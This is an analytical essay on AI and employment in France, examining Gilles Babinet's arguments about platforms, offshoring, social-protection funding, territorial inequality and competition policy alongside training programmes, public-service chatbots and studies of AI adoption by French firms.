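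The module on work is for employees, managers and unions, and anyone can use it to run a session. Café IA wrote it with LaborIA, a public research programme on AI at work, and France Num, a government service that helps small firms go digital. Much of it covers how AI can improve or degrade a job, with cases like the legal department and the warehouse, and employees' rights. For example, a French company with at least 50 employees has to consult its works council when it introduces new technology, and can be fined up to €7,500 if it doesn't. The module contains very little about how to use a chatbot.

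It also recommends that managers keep a register of the AI tools in use and that agreements with unions include a review date. In one exercise, the group lets an AI tool take the minutes of its own discussion, then stops halfway to check what the tool has left out or distorted. This takes little effort, teaches people when to distrust AI, and will still work when the tools change.

The module misreports Noy and Zhang's 40% cut in writing time as a 40% rise in productivity, when the correct figure is 67%. It also gives no results for Café IA, such as what participants learned or whether they worked differently afterwards. A discussion of an hour or two can make people better informed and less afraid, but it can't train an accounting clerk to work as a data analyst.

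### Is training enough?

Arquié told the round table twice that training alone would not be enough. She pointed to the decline of French industry, which created new occupations that laid-off factory workers could not simply move into. Nobody knows yet which jobs AI will create. If they require skills close to those of the jobs that disappear, she said, training is worth trying. If the total number of jobs falls, training will not get everyone a job, and the country will have to decide how to share out income.

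Laure Baquero, a forecaster at Unédic, which runs France's unemployment insurance, was more favourable to training but saw other obstacles. New jobs may appear in a different region from the old ones, or several years too late. Bunel recommended the Danish approach, which encourages firms to adopt AI but makes them help pay for workers to change occupation.

Babinet did not take part in the round table, but Arquié's objection applies to his February 2024 list, because nothing on it deals with the incomes of people who can't retrain. When the Café IA module says that training is indispensable but not sufficient, it is making the milder point that employers also have to discuss the tools with their staff.

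So far, the French data don't show the fall in total employment that worries Arquié most, but they point to a different problem for Babinet. People acquire much of their human capital in their first job. A junior lawyer, for example, learns to spot a bad contract by drafting and correcting hundreds of them. If firms give that work to AI and hire fewer beginners, schools and public programmes will struggle to replace the experience, and there may be too few senior lawyers in fifteen years.

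## Why does he fear wider social and territorial inequality?

At the February 2024 seminar, Babinet made two separate arguments about inequality, neither of which depends much on which tasks AI can do. The first is that platforms weaken the social system that keeps workers productive. The second concerns people who live far from the large cities and feel they have no control over their future.

### How platforms could weaken the workforce

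According to the OFCE summary, Babinet said that platformisation encourages firms to move work abroad. He argued that this leaves the social system with less funding, which lowers the quality of workers, and that in the medium term the economy destroys its own foundations and productivity. He concluded that it would be necessary to fight the platforms head-on. That is harsh, given that he had told the same audience that value now comes from coordinating whole processes, which is what platforms do.

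The summary doesn't make clear whose social system he meant. He may have meant that work would go to countries that spend less on health and schooling, where workers are less healthy and less skilled. Or he may have meant that job losses would deprive the French system of money, so that the French workforce would deteriorate. The second reading fits better with the idea of an economy destroying its own foundations.

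There is some evidence that digital firms send work abroad. Truffat (2025) wrote *Analyse de controverses* for the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), the French state's advisory assembly of employers, unions and associations. Truffat notes that large digital companies have created degraded and fragmented jobs, often abroad, to train their algorithms. A typical task is to mark the pedestrians in thousands of street photos. But many of these jobs never existed in France, so France didn't lose them. Delivery platforms can't move their couriers' work abroad, because couriers have to be in the city where they deliver.

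Office work is easier to move. Most of the customer-support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond worked in the Philippines. An AI tool that helps new agents there catch up with experienced ones makes hiring abroad more attractive, although a better tool might replace the agents altogether.

The next step in the argument is that lost jobs reduce funding for social protection. Contributions on wages pay for a large part of French social protection, which was the subject of the 2018 Institut Montaigne report he took part in. If a company moves 100 jobs abroad and each brought in €1,000 a month in contributions, the system loses €1.2 million a year and must also pay benefits to those who can't find work. The loss ends if all 100 workers find similar jobs in France. So this step depends on a fall in total employment, which AI has not clearly caused so far.

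Platforms can also reduce contributions without moving work abroad, by using self-employed drivers and couriers instead of employees. In France this may matter more than offshoring, but it isn't in the summary. A 2024 European directive makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The step from lower funding to a worse workforce is the weakest. People who can't afford treatment or training become less productive, but this takes years, and a government can raise other taxes or borrow in the meantime. The summary cites no studies or figures for this step.

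Even if Babinet is right about the damage, platforms have little reason to stop avoiding contributions. A firm that avoids €1,000 keeps all of it, while the harm to the workforce is spread across every employer in the country. That is a good argument for regulation, even if the decline he predicts is uncertain.

France's record is more reassuring than his prediction. Verdugo (2025), in *L'IA et l'emploi*, points out that wage inequality there has stayed moderate since the 1970s, a period that includes the spread of computers and extensive offshoring. He also says that raising the minimum wage in line with inflation protected the purchasing power of the lowest paid without adding to unemployment. But the minimum wage doesn't cover the self-employed, so it would offer less protection if platform work grew.

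### Far from the large cities

Babinet made his territorial argument in reply to the essayist Stéphane Rozès, who had said that people close up when they hear about platformisation. Babinet said that people far from the large cities want to control their own destiny, and that this pushes them towards populism. He said that only local technologies will include them, because people want to understand the system that produces their goods. He thought the economy now operates on such a remote scale that local people don't accept it.

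This argument is about control more than income. Suppose a foreign company opens a warehouse in a small town and uses software to manage it from its head office. The town gains jobs and wages, but on Babinet's account, its residents might still turn to populists because nobody there can change how the warehouse works.

He also linked the wish to understand production with concern for the environment, but French protests suggest that the two don't always go together. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2025), Vincent Champain, chair of the think tank Observatoire du long terme, told the June 2025 hearing where Babinet also spoke that the yellow vests and the protests against low-emission zones showed that some groups needed to make themselves heard. The yellow vest movement began in 2018 over fuel taxes, and low-emission zones restrict older, more polluting cars. Both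 protests support Babinet's point about control, but both opposed environmental measures.

It's unclear what "local" means here. He can't just have meant French servers, since he told deputies at the hearing that where data are stored has no effect on the algorithms platforms use. The industrial cluster at Dunkirk would be a better example, because residents can see the factories and might benefit from their waste heat. Café IA brings discussions of AI to people where they live, but that doesn't give them a say over what a company does.

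Public services are a useful test because people in remote areas rely on them and the state has already moved many of them online. In the Senate report *L'IA et l'avenir du service public*, Gacquerre and Michau describe fears that local offices will close, and say that past closures have led to large inequalities in access. They add that online procedures can help people who live far from an office.

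Babinet contributed to a July 2025 report on the same subject, *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* (Agnoux, Theuret and colleagues, 2025). Its introduction cites a survey in which 80% of respondents preferred to deal with a human, even if only during opening hours, while the other 20% preferred an AI messaging service that could answer at any time. But a human is often unavailable. In his chapter, management researcher Marius Bertolucci writes that 54% of calls to the family benefits office and 72% of calls to the public health insurer go unanswered.

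An AI that answers the phone could therefore reduce inequality, if its answers are correct. Bertolucci mentions that IssyGPT, the chatbot of Issy-les-Moulineaux, a town next to Paris, makes mistakes about such things as which pharmacy is on duty. Making a chatbot local is clearly not enough to make it accurate. The report's two editors make fifteen proposals, including training for all the elected officials and public employees concerned, and permanent ways for citizens to take part in decisions about AI. These proposals don't necessarily reflect Babinet's views.

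### Would a concentration of AI jobs widen income gaps?

If firms advertised most of their AI jobs in a few large cities, that might look like proof of a territorial divide.

But it wouldn't by itself show that incomes were diverging. Some of the jobs on offer may go unfilled, and a large firm may advertise from its head office for work done elsewhere. AI specialists are also a small part of the workforce, and the tools they build may have most of their effects in other places.

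In a hypothetical example, a city has 500,000 workers who earn €3,000 a month on average, and a town has 20,000 who earn €2,300. If 1,000 people in the city move from average jobs to AI jobs that pay €5,000, the city's average rises by only €4. If AI replaces 200 office clerks in the town and each loses €1,000 a month, the town's average falls by €10. The city's gain would be visible in job offers, but the town's larger fall in average pay would not. The gap could instead narrow if AI made the town's small firms more productive and they raised wages.

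To test Babinet's fear properly, researchers would need to follow incomes by place of residence over several years and compare areas that had similar industries before AI arrived.

The evidence of a gap between firms is better. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, studied French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. These firms were already larger and more productive than others, and their employment and sales rose after adoption. Employment grew with some uses of AI, such as computer security, and fell with others, such as administrative processes. If adopters are mostly in large cities, their growth could widen territorial gaps too. But the data predate ChatGPT, which is much cheaper and easier for a small firm to start using than most earlier AI.

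### Competition policy and a clash with the Americans

Babinet's main remedy is a competition policy with political support. He said competition authorities can't take on the largest companies on their own, and that Europe would have to accept a clash with the Americans. Antonin agreed that the biggest companies were capturing the new AI markets, and wanted competition law, which had focused on market shares, to pay more attention to innovation.

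By June 2025, Babinet thought Europe was avoiding that clash. He told the National Assembly that the European Commission was hesitating to use its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, because of the confrontation with the United States. The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. It deals mainly with content and transparency rather than competition or jobs, but the Commission's hesitation illustrates his point that legal powers are of little use without political will.

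He also wanted a law requiring social networks to let users choose their own recommendation algorithm, as Bluesky and Mastodon do. This is his most concrete proposal for giving people control over technology, but it would not help a courier whose app selects which deliveries to offer.

Competition policy helps small firms more than it helps workers. Truffat warns that small subcontractors that can't afford AI may become more dependent on their clients. If those subcontractors could choose between several platforms, they could refuse bad terms. But competing platforms can still all move work abroad or use self-employed drivers, and competition might push them to cut labour costs further. To protect social funding, Babinet would need changes to employment law or to the way France collects contributions.

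### Why he prefers law to ethics

When the economist Nadia Antonin raised the idea of building ethics into AI from the start, Babinet replied that, in Marxist terms, ethics creates an asymmetry in favour of capital. He said a company's ethics committee will go as far as the company finds acceptable, but not against its interests. He believed more in law than in ethics. He also thought regulators were so preoccupied with Isaac Asimov's robot novels that they were tempted to regulate through ethics.

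His suspicion of ethics committees is reasonable. A company usually chooses the members of its committee and can ignore their advice. If an AI system would save €10 million a year by cutting jobs, the committee may be able to improve its design but is unlikely to stop it. Winston Maxwell was more favourable at the seminar, describing ethics by design as a process that makes a company ask questions about its AI. That can prevent mistakes the company would want to avoid anyway, such as using a tool that rejects good candidates.

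Babinet thought the principles of the GDPR were sound, but complained that Ireland and France apply it very differently. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a weak regulator there affects people across the EU. Truffat adds that digital technology spreads much faster than legislators can adopt and apply rules.

### Local technology and open markets

Babinet's wish for local technology is in tension with his defence of trade. At the same seminar, he said that specialisation between nations was very efficient and that talk of sovereignty often came with contempt for the market. He thought it unrealistic to promise Europeans that they would make computer chips again, and he counted the aircraft maker Airbus as the only success among European industrial plans in 70 years.

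Specialisation makes production harder to understand from any one place. A phone may contain parts from a dozen countries, and no one in a French village can see how it is put together. Airbus, his one example of success, also spreads production over several countries, making wings in Britain and assembling many of its planes in Toulouse.

He could reasonably want both if he meant them for different things. Chips are easy to ship, so France can buy them abroad, while waste collection, water and heating have to be provided near the people who use them. He also thought Europe could specialise in combining AI with environmental services. But most of what people buy, and most of the software they use at work, would still come from as far away as before.

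The government has since moved further towards sovereignty. In Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi*, an account of a hearing on 4 November 2026, the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, argues for favouring European technology and using public contracts to support French suppliers. That might reduce dependence on American firms, but a Paris company's model is not necessarily more local to someone in a small town than a Californian one.

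### Who bears the costs?

Mireille Elbaum, who specialises in social protection, asked the seminar's most direct question about inequality: who bears the costs of adjustment, and how do firms share the value? She also wanted work to be organised in ways that develop employees' abilities, and warned that AI recruitment tools reproduce recruiters' prejudices on a large scale.

The closest thing to a reply from Babinet in the summary is his attack on platforms. It partly answers the first question, since it implies that platforms leave workers and the social system to bear the costs. He didn't say who should pay for retraining, or how an ordinary firm should divide the gains between its owners, staff and customers. Antonin came closer to answering when she said that companies, unions and employers' organisations should decide at their own level how to reorganise work.

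The CESE study covers more of Elbaum's question, but it is not a formal opinion and doesn't take sides. The assembly adopted it in January 2025 to set out the arguments for and against several claims, including that AI will increase inequality at work. Truffat reports that employees who take on new tasks should be able to get raises, but that they would negotiate from a weak position and that having fewer tasks could push wages down. The study also contrasts the view that AI favours the highly qualified with the evidence that beginners catch up.

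Its examples on hiring are also mixed. Many American employers prefer graduates of expensive universities, which members of some racial groups seldom attend, so a tool that uses this criterion will discriminate against those groups. But one company that used AI to screen candidates reported a 14% rise in its hiring of women. By its own account, the study lacked sufficiently reliable sources on how AI will affect the prospects of less qualified people, the group for whom Elbaum's question matters most. Its discussion of inequality hardly mentions territory, except as a possible ground for discrimination in hiring.

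The study ends by calling for more negotiation within companies, including over how to share productivity gains. Such negotiation is still limited, although the number of company agreements on AI has risen noticeably over about five years. Babinet's remedies mostly address relations between companies. For example, a competition authority could stop a platform from squeezing a law firm, but it couldn't make the firm give its paralegals a shorter week. Babinet believes in binding law, so he might support a law requiring companies to negotiate over the gains from AI, but he didn't propose one at the seminar.
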